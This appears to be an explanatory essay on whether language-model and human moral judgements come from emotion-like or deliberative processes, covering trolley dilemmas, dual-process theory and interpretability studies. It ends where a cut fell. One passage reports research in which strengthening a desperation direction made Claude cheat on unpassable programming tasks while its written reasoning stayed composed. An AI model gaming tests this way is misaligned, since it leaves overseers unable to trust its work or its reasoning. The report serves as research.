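# Attributing AI judgements to affective versus deliberative drivers

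## What it means to say that emotion or deliberation drives a judgement

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, give moral verdicts when asked and make morally loaded choices when given tasks. Attributing such a judgement means saying what produced it. Psychologists have long asked whether a person's verdict came from emotion or deliberation. Researchers now ask whether a model's judgement came from something that works as emotion does in people or something that works as weighing reasons does. This question is about causes and functions, and is separate from whether a model feels anything.

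Researchers in both fields ask whether it is acceptable to push one person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar that is about to hit five people. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, presented this and 59 other scenarios to 30 people and, 30 times each, to two models from OpenAI's long-superseded GPT-3.5 family. Both the people and the models distinguished harm done in person from harm done at a distance, such as turning the boxcar onto a track where it will hit one person. The models made this distinction far more sharply than the people did.

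Suppose a model says not to push one person to their death to save five others. Perhaps the description triggered something that functions as horror, and this determined the answer. Perhaps the model compared five deaths with one and gave more weight to a duty not to kill, or applied a rule against using a person as a tool. It may only have reproduced the verdict that most people give in the many discussions of this puzzle in its training text, which is neither emotion nor deliberation in any useful sense. Or its developer may have rewarded cautious answers to questions about violence. Some of these explanations are compatible, since rewards for caution could have produced a functional horror of violence.

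### Two theories about people

The bridge case is a sacrificial dilemma, a case in which harming one person would save several. Most people reject the push but approve of flipping a switch that diverts the vehicle from five people onto one, though both acts trade one life for five. Since 2001, Joshua Greene and his colleagues have proposed dual-process theory as an explanation. According to Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, the thought of harming someone at close quarters triggers a negative emotional response that overrides any inclination to make the trade. On their account, flipping a switch triggers no comparable response, so reasoning about outcomes decides the judgement.

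Philosophers call a judgement consequentialist if it follows the best outcome (utilitarianism is the best-known version) and deontological if it follows a duty or prohibition. *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2007) ties utilitarian judgements to controlled thinking and non-utilitarian ones to automatic emotional responses. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings that are efficient but inflexible and a manual mode that is flexible but inefficient.

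This theory is about what causes a verdict, so it allows for reasoning that has no effect on the verdict. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, points out that someone who rejects the push may reason about it at length and still fit the theory, as long as the reasoning only rationalises a verdict that an emotional response had already fixed.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people normally make a moral judgement first and look for reasons afterwards. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and don't regret it. Most people condemn them at once and then try to justify the judgement. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they bring up emotional harm, though the story rules it out. Many end by saying that they can't explain why it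 is wrong but know that it is.

Haidt's social intuitionist model builds on such cases. Haidt defines a moral intuition as the sudden appearance of a verdict in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred a conclusion. Moral reasoning is conscious mental work that transforms information about people in order to reach a verdict. In the model, intuition usually produces the verdict and reasoning then defends it, as a lawyer defends a client. Reasons mostly affect other people, by triggering new intuitions in them. A person may also reason privately to a conclusion by sheer logic, typically against a weak intuition, or imagine someone else's position and so trigger a competing intuition, but Haidt expects both to be uncommon.

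The theories agree that automatic responses are powerful but disagree about what a chain of reasons does. Greene thinks controlled thinking can reach its own verdicts and sometimes overrule the automatic response, while Haidt thinks this is rare. The same disagreement can be tested in a language model. If the text a model writes before its answer helps determine that answer, changing the text should change the answer, whereas if the text only defends an answer that was already settled, the answer should stay the same.

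### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software picks a token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. This choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different verdicts on different runs. Researchers therefore ask the question many times and report how often the model gives each verdict, or they compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly.

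A language model processes each word through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each word position, called the activation at that layer and position. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use information from earlier positions, so the numbers for a word come to reflect what preceded it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that early layers mostly encoded the emotional connotations of single words, while later layers encoded what the passage as a whole implied. Many concepts correspond to a direction, which is a pattern in the activations that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present, and can add or subtract it while the model runs.

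Many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This text is output like any other, but the model also takes it as input, so it may affect everything that comes after it.

Training sets a model's parameters in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of mostly human writing. Knowledge of emotion helps with this because, as Sofroniew and colleagues observe, a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. During post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant, often using human ratings or automatic rewards. Sofroniew and colleagues liken the assistant to a character that the model writes, somewhat as a novelist would. Developers cannot specify the character's conduct for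 every situation, and where their specification runs out, the model falls back on what it learned about people in pretraining. This gives some reason, even without direct evidence, to expect an analogue of emotion in a model's judgements.

### Affective and deliberative drivers

A driver of a judgement is a cause that, if changed while everything else is held fixed, changes the verdict or its probability. It can be a feature of the input, an internal component, a stretch of written reasoning or a training signal. An affective driver, such as a represented fear or anger that shifts the verdict, plays the role that emotion plays in people. A deliberative driver plays the role of weighing reasons, for example by comparing outcomes or applying a rule step by step. Both are defined by function, so neither requires a brain, a racing heart or a feeling.

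Greene's more recent account makes the two roles easier to tell apart. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (Greene, 2023) takes up an idea that the psychologist Fiery Cushman borrowed from the theory of learning. On this view, some judgements draw on a value that past reinforcement has attached directly to an act, such as a negative value attached to pushing people. Others draw on an explicit picture of what the act would cause, with values attached to the outcomes. This suggests a rough test. If the stakes rise from five lives to five thousand, a verdict based on comparing outcomes should become more favourable to the push. A verdict based on aversion to the act should barely change, but it should change when something strengthens or weakens the aversion, even if the relevant facts stay the same.

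The test is rough because a person (or model) who reasons carefully from the rule "never kill" will also ignore how many lives are at stake. Ignoring the stakes is therefore weak evidence that emotion drives a judgement. It is better evidence if the judgement changes with the strength of the emotion.

Weighing options also involves emotion. Cushman and colleagues distinguish alarm-bell emotions, which call for a particular response and are hard to outweigh, from currency emotions, which add or subtract some weight for an option. One of their examples of a currency emotion is the desire for ice cream on a hot day, which competes with the desire to stay slim. Concern for the five people on the track may be the reason their deaths count in the comparison at all. If a model represented something like that concern and used it to compare outcomes, its verdict would have both an affective and a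 deliberative driver. A study that forced a choice between the two would misdescribe such a case.

Speed is a poor guide to whether emotion or deliberation drove a judgement, though it is often used as one because it is easier to observe. Greene now accepts that consequentialist verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas are not reliably slower, but still claims that distinct processes, one more emotional and one more rational, produce the competing answers. Kahane points out that linguistic intuitions, such as a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical, are automatic but seem to involve no emotion, and that being torn between two bad options is an emotion that arises only during slow, effortful thought. Haidt likewise warns that the contrast between intuition and reasoning is not one between emotion and cognition, since intuition is itself a form of cognition. Speed is even less informative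 for a language model, because the model runs through the same stack of layers to produce "no" as to produce a word in a proof, and the main thing that varies is how many words it writes.

The content of a verdict is also a poor guide to whether emotion or deliberation drove it. Kant argued that one must not lie even to prevent a murder, while most people find it obvious that one should lie. In this case the verdict that follows a rule came from argument, and the verdict based on the outcome is the quick, intuitive one. Cushman and colleagues, Greene among them, accept that people sometimes reason their way to deontological verdicts.

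Kahane goes further and doubts that people who approve of the push are doing utilitarian reasoning at all. Everyone can see that five is more than one, so he attributes the effort to weighing a duty to save against a duty not to harm. He notes that when a survey lets these people choose between "permissible" and "required", they almost always call the push permissible, whereas a strict utilitarian would have to call it required. Other readings of the evidence are possible, but if Kahane is even partly right, we can't tell from the answer "push" whether a person or a model reached it by adding up consequences.

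With models, a third shortcut is to treat the written reasoning as the deliberation and everything unwritten as the gut reaction. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes a counterexample. Researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not pass honestly and artificially strengthened a direction for desperation. The model cheated more often, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so an affective driver changed the behaviour without showing in the text. Deliberation can also happen without being written down. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier findings of multi-step computation inside language models, so a model that replies with a single word may still have gone through several steps to reach it.

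### Which cause a study has found

Suppose a model answers no to a trolley problem that involves pushing someone, but yes when the push is replaced with a switch. The experimenter has found an input feature that changes the verdict, but not the internal component through which the wording affected the answer. That component could be a direction representing horror, a step that compares kinds of harm, or a stored association with a famous puzzle. Even after finding it, the experimenter would still need to ask which training signal produced it.

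Moral psychologists have had to learn to keep these questions apart. Cushman and colleagues begin with the features that people respond to. One candidate comes from the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a harm as the means to a good end is worse than causing it as a side effect. The legal scholar John Mikhail tested this with two cases in which a trolley on a looped side track kills one person. In one, the victim's body stops the trolley; in the other, a heavy object behind the victim does. People judged the first case worse, although nobody pushes anybody in either. The difference was much smaller than between the bridge and switch cases. Cushman and colleagues treat the process that produces this pattern of verdicts as a separate question, and the origin of the principles as another, for which they offer only hypotheses. Kahane similarly points out that a claim about which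 factors judgements respond to can be true while the dual-process theory is false, and vice versa.

Research on language models often fails to separate the questions. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to the narrator of everyday moral situations without changing the act. For example, someone buys a puppy from a breeder "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, by more than a point on average in the most sensitive model. This is good evidence that the emotion in the text is a driver of the rating. Saim and Jiang motivate the experiment with Haidt's and Greene's theories, and they suggest that models absorb links between emotion and moral evaluation from text by human authors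 who judge in this way. They may well be right, but the ratings cannot confirm it, because they would be the same whichever component carried the effect and wherever the effect came from.

The gap matters for one of their results, in which remorse raised acceptability even though it is a negative emotion. A natural explanation is that remorse counts in the narrator's favour, as a sign that they take the wrong seriously. If so, the emotion in the text worked as a reason that a purely deliberative process could have weighed, and its effect need not have had an affective driver.

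The question about training can also have an answer with more than one part. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inherited its emotion directions from pretraining, and post-training changed how they activate. Someone who traces a verdict to such a direction would have to say whether they are explaining why the direction exists or how strongly it was active in that case.

### Whose emotion it is

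The remorse in Saim and Jiang's scenarios is the narrator's, expressed in the text. A model that processes the text will probably also form an internal representation of the emotion concept, which can differ from any emotion the text describes. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, and varied only the dose. When the dose was dangerous, a direction for terror became stronger in the later layers, although nobody in the message was afraid.

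A model can represent a fear that is not its own, even in a functional sense. A reader represents the terror of a novel's characters, and a model that considers the bridge case may represent the terror of the person about to fall. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a different set for those of the other party. Neither set was specific to the assistant, and similar directions appeared in dialogues between two generic characters. They also found no persistent activity that encodes an emotional state of the assistant, though the model might recover such a state from earlier text through attention. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and produced by representations of emotion concepts. In this sense, a represented fear counts as the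 assistant's when it influences the assistant's behaviour as fear would influence a person's.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, consider this too lenient. They argue that human emotions have two functions. Emotions interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns, which is why the same event can frighten one person and excite another. They also reorganise processing across several systems at once. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last until the episode ends. Goldenberg and Gross see partial evidence of the first function in Claude, but they think a consistent direction for fear looks more like a learned concept than like human fear, whose brain patterns vary from one occasion to the next. They find the evidence for the second function insufficient,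 because the emotion directions alter the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

They argue that because each run through the network has a fixed structure, a model's attention does not narrow. This inference seems too quick. A model uses its current activations to compute which earlier words to draw on, so whether a fear direction narrows that selection is an open empirical question. Their demand for a change that lasts through an episode and affects several processes is harder to answer with experiments that mainly count altered outputs.

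Attributing a judgement to emotion doesn't require everything Goldenberg and Gross ask for. A represented emotion is an affective driver if it shifts the model's verdict as that emotion would shift a person's, even if it doesn't speed up decisions or outlast the answer. Recording a strong fear direction while a model considers the bridge case isn't enough, because it shows only that the model represents fear, possibly the victim's. To call that fear a driver of the verdict, a researcher would have to weaken it and see the answer change.

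## What imaging, brain damage and mental load showed in people

Psychologists have tested the causal claims of dual-process theory by scanning people's brains, distracting them while they made judgements, and studying patients with brain damage. Researchers use comparable methods on language models when they record activations, restrict written reasoning or disable components, so it helps to know the flaws in the human studies.

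Researchers agree that people judge the switch and the push differently, but disagree about why. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) cites a study of 70,000 people in 42 countries as part of the evidence for the difference.

### Brain scans and response times

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, to scan students while they judged 60 dilemmas. They ran the study twice, with nine students each time. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. Two coders sorted the moral ones into personal and impersonal. A dilemma counted as personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group,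 and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. The push met this definition, and so did taking one person's organs to give to five others. The switch did not, because it only redirects the trolley.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less activity in areas linked to working memory. In the second run, which also recorded response times, people took longer to call a personal act appropriate than inappropriate. There was no such difference for the other dilemmas.

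The experimenters controlled only which dilemma a person read, and observed the brain activity and the verdicts. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out that the scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer. The extra activity could therefore have been a reaction to a gruesome story, with no effect on the verdict.

Greene and colleagues took the slower responses of people who approved of the push as strong evidence that emotion influenced the judgement and did not merely accompany it. When the word "red" appears in green ink, people are slow to name the colour because reading the word interferes. Greene and colleagues argued that, similarly, someone who approves of the push has to answer against an automatic emotional response, which takes time.

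In 2009 McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the response times dilemma by dilemma and found that the delay was an artefact. Some of the personal dilemmas gave no good reason for the harm, and almost everyone rejected them quickly. These dilemmas lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers and drew hardly any "appropriate" ones. Without those dilemmas, the difference disappeared. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted this and agreed that the response times had never supported the theory. Liane Young, later a co-author of the main patient study, had already found the flaw in a similar reanalysis.

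Greene also argued that the critics had confused dual-process theory with the personal/impersonal distinction. The distinction was only a first guess at what triggers the emotional response to the push, and the theory could be right even if that guess is wrong (the trigger might be physical contact, or intention). This seems logically correct to me, but it doesn't replace the lost evidence. Without the delay, the 2001 study no longer shows that the activity affected anybody's answer.

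It is also unclear whether the activity was emotional. Greene and colleagues inferred emotion from which regions were active, and such reverse inference is weak when a region takes part in many processes. Researchers now discuss several of these regions as part of the default mode network, which is most active when people are not busy with a task. Quinlan and Cohen cite evidence that its activity can track how much detail a person is holding in mind rather than the emotional tone of the experience. The philosopher Colin Klein concluded in 2011 that the imaging was "an extremely weak test" of the theory.

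A small result in the 2001 paper supports the same conclusion. Five participants also named the colours of emotional and neutral words, and the emotional words caused no significant activity in the areas that had responded to personal dilemmas. Greene and colleagues reasonably concluded that those areas were not just responding to emotional vocabulary, but the result also means that a standard emotional stimulus did not significantly activate the supposed emotion areas. The scanner could not image the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, which some researchers already thought important for moral judgement.

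Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, compared brain activity across different answers to the same class of difficult personal dilemmas. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control, was more active when people approved of the harm. This is still a correlation, but it ties brain activity to the answer people gave. An area linked to emotion was also more active when people approved, and Greene and colleagues accepted that this challenged any simple division in which consequentialist judgement is all cognition and the opposite judgement all emotion.

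### Judging with a second task to do

Greene and colleagues ran the load study, published online in 2007 and in print in 2008, partly because of the flaw in the response times. They tested 82 students only on "high-conflict" dilemmas, in which the harm has a clear benefit and people disagree about it. Each dilemma ran across a screen as text while digits scrolled beneath it. In the load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. If consequentialist answers depend on controlled thinking, the extra task should make them slower, rarer or both.

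Mental load slowed consequentialist answers but did not make them less common. Deontological answers were slightly, but not significantly, faster under load. The study therefore supports the predicted effect on speed but not the predicted effect on which answers people gave.

The load experiment is better causal evidence than the scans because the experimenters imposed the load. However, it is evidence about controlled thinking, since nothing in the experiment raised or lowered an emotion. Deontological answers did not slow down under load, so they probably need little attention. That fits an emotional reaction, but it fits a well-learned rule equally well. The comparison between the two kinds of answer also has a weakness, because the participants' own choices determined which dilemmas ended up in which group. The stable proportion of consequentialist answers makes this less worrying.

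Another puzzle was that consequentialist answers were not slower in general. Greene split the participants by how often they gave such answers. Without load, people who often gave consequentialist answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while people who rarely gave them were slower to do so. Load slowed only the consequentialist answers in both groups. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds up people who often give consequentialist answers, and left its nature to later research.

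Later experimenters mostly asked the more useful question of whether load or haste changes what people decide. Trémolière and Bonnefon had 213 people memorise dot patterns while judging whether to kill one person to save five or 500. Heavier load reduced approval when five lives were at stake and had no effect when 500 were, as one would expect if a huge benefit makes the consequentialist answer easy. Critics noticed that, in the same data, the number of lives changed people's answers only under heavy load or time pressure. Their reading is hard to reconcile with a theory in which comparing outcomes takes effort.

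Other studies did not find an effect of mental load or time pressure. Houston (2010), in *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, a Harvard master's thesis, reported four online experiments with nearly 700 people in total. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested over 1,400 people. Those under time pressure gave consequentialist answers to 48.6% of dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for those who had to wait. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. A separate experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of load.

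Rehren's meta-analysis combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies put people under mental load or time limits, tired them out beforehand, or used instructions or exercises meant to encourage thought or intuition. The pooled effect on verdicts was 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The effect was 0.05 when the analysis was limited to high-conflict personal dilemmas, which Greene and colleagues had recommended for testing the theory.

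Even 0.06 may be too high. There were fewer small studies with unfavourable results than expected, which suggests that some went unpublished. One standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02 and another to −0.11, though the second tends to overcorrect. Rehren also pooled 12 studies that used process dissociation, a method that estimates consequentialist and deontological tendencies separately, and found a non-significant effect of 0.11.

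These results don't rule out a small effect in some settings. Studies whose checks showed that the manipulation had worked averaged 0.11, with an interval just above zero. Student samples and European samples both averaged 0.15, and Rehren found no explanation for either result in any version of the theory. The meta-analysis covers verdicts, so it doesn't contradict the slowdown that Greene and colleagues reported. Baron and Gürçay's 2017 meta-analysis of response times is more relevant to that slowdown. According to Quinlan and Cohen, it found no convincing evidence of a fast deontological response that slower reasoning sometimes overrides.

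A defender of the theory can argue that the manipulations didn't work. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, notes that time limits usually last 5 to 10 seconds, which may be long enough to think, and that participants can start deliberating while they read the instructions. Rehren replies that if the manipulations don't work, the studies that used them can't support the theory either. I think this is right, and it leaves very little experimental support for the claim that deliberation changes people's verdicts in these dilemmas.

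### Patients who lack the emotional response

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The researchers had measured the patients' emotional deficits separately from the moral task. All six had impaired skin-conductance responses (changes in sweating that accompany arousal) to emotionally charged pictures. A clinician who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. Their intelligence was largely intact, though two had poor general memory scores and one scored outside the normal range on two tests of executive function.

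The patients, 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain judged 50 scenarios. The three groups did not differ significantly on the 18 non-moral or 11 impersonal scenarios. Nor did they differ on eight personal scenarios that almost everyone rejects, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The remaining 13 were high-conflict, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. On every one of these, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group endorsed the harm. Their odds of doing so were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. (Greene later described this as about five times as many consequentialist judgements, but odds are not rates. If 30% of healthy people endorsed an act, odds 4.7 times as high would correspond to about 67% of patients.)

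This was a natural experiment, since nobody assigned the damage, but it can help show whether emotion influences moral judgements or merely follows from them, which scans can't. If emotion merely followed, people without the emotion should judge normally, and these patients did not. Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in this class of dilemmas. The patients judged the other scenarios normally, so a general loss of moral understanding would not explain the result.

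The conclusion also requires that the damage changed the verdicts by reducing emotion. Koenigs and colleagues proposed that, without an emotional reaction, the patients fall back on explicit norms they still know, including maximising welfare and not harming others. In the baby-abandonment case, these norms support the same verdict, so the patients judge normally. In the high-conflict cases, the norms support different verdicts, and the proposal doesn't explain why patients would choose to maximise welfare.

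The behavioural finding has held up well. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a paper on people who have trouble identifying their own emotions, lists ten studies in which patients with ventromedial damage, frontal brain injury or frontotemporal dementia were more likely to endorse the consequentialist option. Measurements during the task support the emotional explanation. The review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas endorse harm less often, and that ventromedial patients do not produce these responses before endorsing it.

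It is less clear what the damage removes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like more emotion. Koenigs and colleagues reply that these patients have weak social emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but poor control of anger when provoked directly. The clinical record supports this. But an explanation that can appeal to too little emotion in one task and too much in another needs a measurement of emotion in each.

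The patients' trouble may not be purely emotional. *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) found a deficit in how such patients judge what someone meant to do. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* describes them as judging mainly by outcome, even when a harm was accidental or an attempt failed. If they generally neglect anything beyond the outcome, that would explain why they approve of the push. Reduced emotion might cause this neglect, or it might be a separate effect of the same damage.

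In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of consequentialist options less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed heightened arousal. Patients with ventromedial damage show the opposite pattern on both measures. The result fits the idea that more emotion means fewer consequentialist answers, but dual-process theory had not singled out the hippocampus as part of either process.

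The neuroscientists Moll and de Oliveira-Souza argued in 2007 that the patients' results count against the theory. The damage included part of the prefrontal cortex that Greene had associated with consequentialist reasoning, so the patients should have given fewer consequentialist answers. Greene replied that losing the emotional response removes the conflict, which makes the damaged part less necessary, and that an undamaged area further to the side could do the reasoning. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza saw little evidence for this division of labour.

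Greene's own view of the ventromedial region has since changed. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) discusses Shenhav and Greene's account, in which the region combines emotional responses with other considerations into an overall judgement, but favours a role in regulating emotion. On either account, damage there does not simply switch emotion off. I think the patient studies remain the best human evidence that emotion contributes to these verdicts, but they are weaker evidence for Greene's division between emotion and reasoning.

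### Consequentialist or just counterintuitive

All of these studies treat approval of the harm as consequentialist and disapproval as deontological. Kahane's main objection is that in the standard dilemmas the consequentialist answer is also the counterintuitive one. If approving of the push takes effort or engages control regions, that may be because any counterintuitive answer does. Separating the effect of consequentialist reasoning from the effect of going against intuition requires cases where the consequentialist answer is the intuitive one, such as lying to prevent a murder.

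Kahane and colleagues scanned people as they judged cases where the intuitive verdict was deontological and cases where it was consequentialist. Counterintuitive verdicts were harder and were accompanied by activity in a part of the anterior cingulate cortex associated with emotional conflict, whether they were consequentialist or deontological. Differences in brain activity depended largely on how intuitive the verdict was. In a 2014 reply, Paxton, Bruni and Greene disputed that the deontological verdicts classed as counterintuitive really were, citing an experiment that prompted some participants to reflect. The particular cases are still worth debating, but Kahane's design is clearly better, because the original dilemmas can't separate the effect of a verdict's content from the effect of its intuitiveness.

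The dilemmas have another problem. Kahane and Shackel asked five professional philosophers to assess the set that Koenigs and colleagues used. The philosophers found a choice between consequentialist and deontological options in only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones. Restricting the analysis to high-conflict cases, as Greene now recommends, removes the worst of these dilemmas but doesn't address the confound with intuitiveness.

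Bago and De Neys directly tested whether people reach consequentialist answers by correcting an initial refusal. If they do, they should often start with "no" and switch. Participants first answered under conditions meant to prevent deliberation, including a deadline and a dot pattern to remember. They then considered the dilemma again and gave a final answer. Only about 11% of the answer pairs switched from deontological to consequentialist. In about 74% both answers were consequentialist, and in 10% both were deontological. Roughly 87% of consequentialist final answers had been consequentialist from the start.

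This is strong evidence against the idea that people need slow reasoning to reach a consequentialist answer. It is weaker evidence about the bridge case. About 85% of the final answers were consequentialist, whereas most people refuse to push someone off the bridge, so many of the dilemmas can't have provoked the resistance the theory is about.

People who refuse the trade also seem drawn to it. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) compared dilemmas where the two considerations conflict and dilemmas where they agree. Participants who gave deontological answers were less confident and found the decision harder when there was a conflict, and a demanding memory task did not change this. Białek and De Neys concluded that both kinds of answer arise intuitively. If so, mental load can't remove one and leave the other, which might be why the pooled effect is so small.

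### How much of the theory is left

Over the years, Greene has given up the 2001 response-time claim, the personal/impersonal distinction as originally drawn, and the expectation that consequentialist answers are reliably slower. He continues to hold that distinct processes produce the competing answers. Quinlan and Cohen complain that the newer version of his theory, which contrasts the value of an act with the value of its outcomes, still doesn't specify when each process operates or how they interact.

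Quinlan and Cohen's larger complaint is that the theory can't fail, because researchers use it to label the data. Calling "push" a consequentialist judgement assumes that there are only two ways to reach an answer, that each always favours the same option, and that neither makes mistakes. A person who intended to save the most lives but misjudged the case would count as deontological. Quinlan and Cohen ask defenders to name a pattern of results that would refute the theory. I think this goes a bit far, because McGuire and colleagues refuted a specific prediction and Greene conceded it. But the broader theory survived by revision, and it is hard to say what result would have refuted it.

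Quinlan and Cohen prefer psychological value theory, which Cohen and colleagues developed. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about which option is worth more until it passes a threshold, so choices between options of similar value are slow and inconsistent. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model accounts for over 90% of the variance in choices and response times across several experiments. It explains the bridge case as a bias towards inaction. The model makes precise predictions but doesn't explain where the bias comes from. An aversion to pushing people is an obvious candidate, and a single decision process could easily have an emotional input.

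Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 130 people judge the classic switch and bridge dilemmas and then read an argument from ChatGPT against their own answer. The researchers predicted fewer reversals in the bridge case because strong emotional reactions should resist argument. Instead, about 37% of participants reversed their answer in the bridge case and about 32% in the switch case. The experiment was exploratory, and it tested how people revise a judgement, which Greene's theory doesn't directly cover. Still, it suggests that a refusal to push is less fixed than the word "automatic" implies.

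### Using the human studies as a template

The human evidence doesn't support reading a language model's refusals in the dilemmas as emotion and its approvals as deliberation. Even in people, consequentialist answers are often immediate, and the two kinds of answer don't correspond neatly to two processes.

The standard dilemmas also need revision before researchers use them to test a model. A few lopsided items produced the field's most influential response-time result, and nobody noticed for years because the analysis averaged over them. Researchers can easily report each item separately for a model, so there is little excuse for repeating the mistake. The set should include cases where the intuitive answer is the consequentialist one, as well as unpublished cases, which a model is less likely to answer from memory.

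Restricting a model's written reasoning resembles putting a person under mental load, but the human results don't provide a firm benchmark for it. If load barely affects people's verdicts, a model whose verdicts change a lot when it can't write out its reasoning is behaving unlike people. The change would still show that the written reasoning affects the model's verdicts.

The patient studies are a better model to copy, mainly because of their controls. Koenigs and colleagues established the emotional deficit with separate tests, checked intelligence and memory, included people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and found a difference only where the theory predicted one. An experimenter who disables a supposed fear component in a language model should likewise show that the change reduces fear-like behaviour outside the dilemmas, that general ability survives, and that disabling a comparable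 component doesn't have the same effect. Even these checks may not be enough. Ventromedial damage does more than blunt emotion, which researchers learned from the ultimatum game and the studies of intention and would have missed with a single set of moral questions.

Almost all of the human evidence concerns hypothetical cases. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told people that five mice in a cage would receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. Among those who faced real mice, 16% let the five be shocked, while 34% of those who only read about the situation said they would. Questionnaires meant to measure consequentialist tendencies did not predict what people did with the real mice. What a model says about trolley problems may therefore be a poor guide to what drives its choices when it acts as an agent.

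## What a double dissociation proves

The patients with ventromedial damage approved of harm more often than other people in high-conflict dilemmas, but judged the remaining cases normally. Psychologists call this a single dissociation, meaning that one manipulation or injury affects task A but not task B. In a double dissociation, a second one affects B but not A. Many researchers treat this as strong evidence that the two tasks depend on different processes. It is fairly strong, but it doesn't show what those processes are.

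Suppose an experimenter can disable either of two components, X and Y, in a language model, and gives the model two tests. In the rule test, the model judges whether an act breaks a stated rule, and in the outcome test, it identifies which option leaves more people alive. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Rule test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95% | 90% |
| X disabled | 94% | 55% |
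| Y disabled | 60% | 89% |

If the experimenter had disabled only X, the results would not show that X compares outcomes, because the outcome test may be harder. Suppose both tests use a single general capacity, such as keeping track of the details in a story. The intact model has 100 units of it, the rule test needs 20 and the outcome test needs 80. Disabling X removes 50 units, which leaves enough for the rule test but not for the outcome test, even though X has no special connection with outcomes.

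Disabling Y spoiled only the rule test, which rules out the explanation that both tests use the same capacity and the outcome test always needs more of it. If that were true, any damage that spoiled the rule test would also spoil the outcome test.

The same reasoning applies to brain scans. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, describe a single dissociation as the weakest evidence for separate processes. If a manipulation activates one region more than another, both regions may be responding to the same process, one more strongly than the other.

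### How one process can look like two

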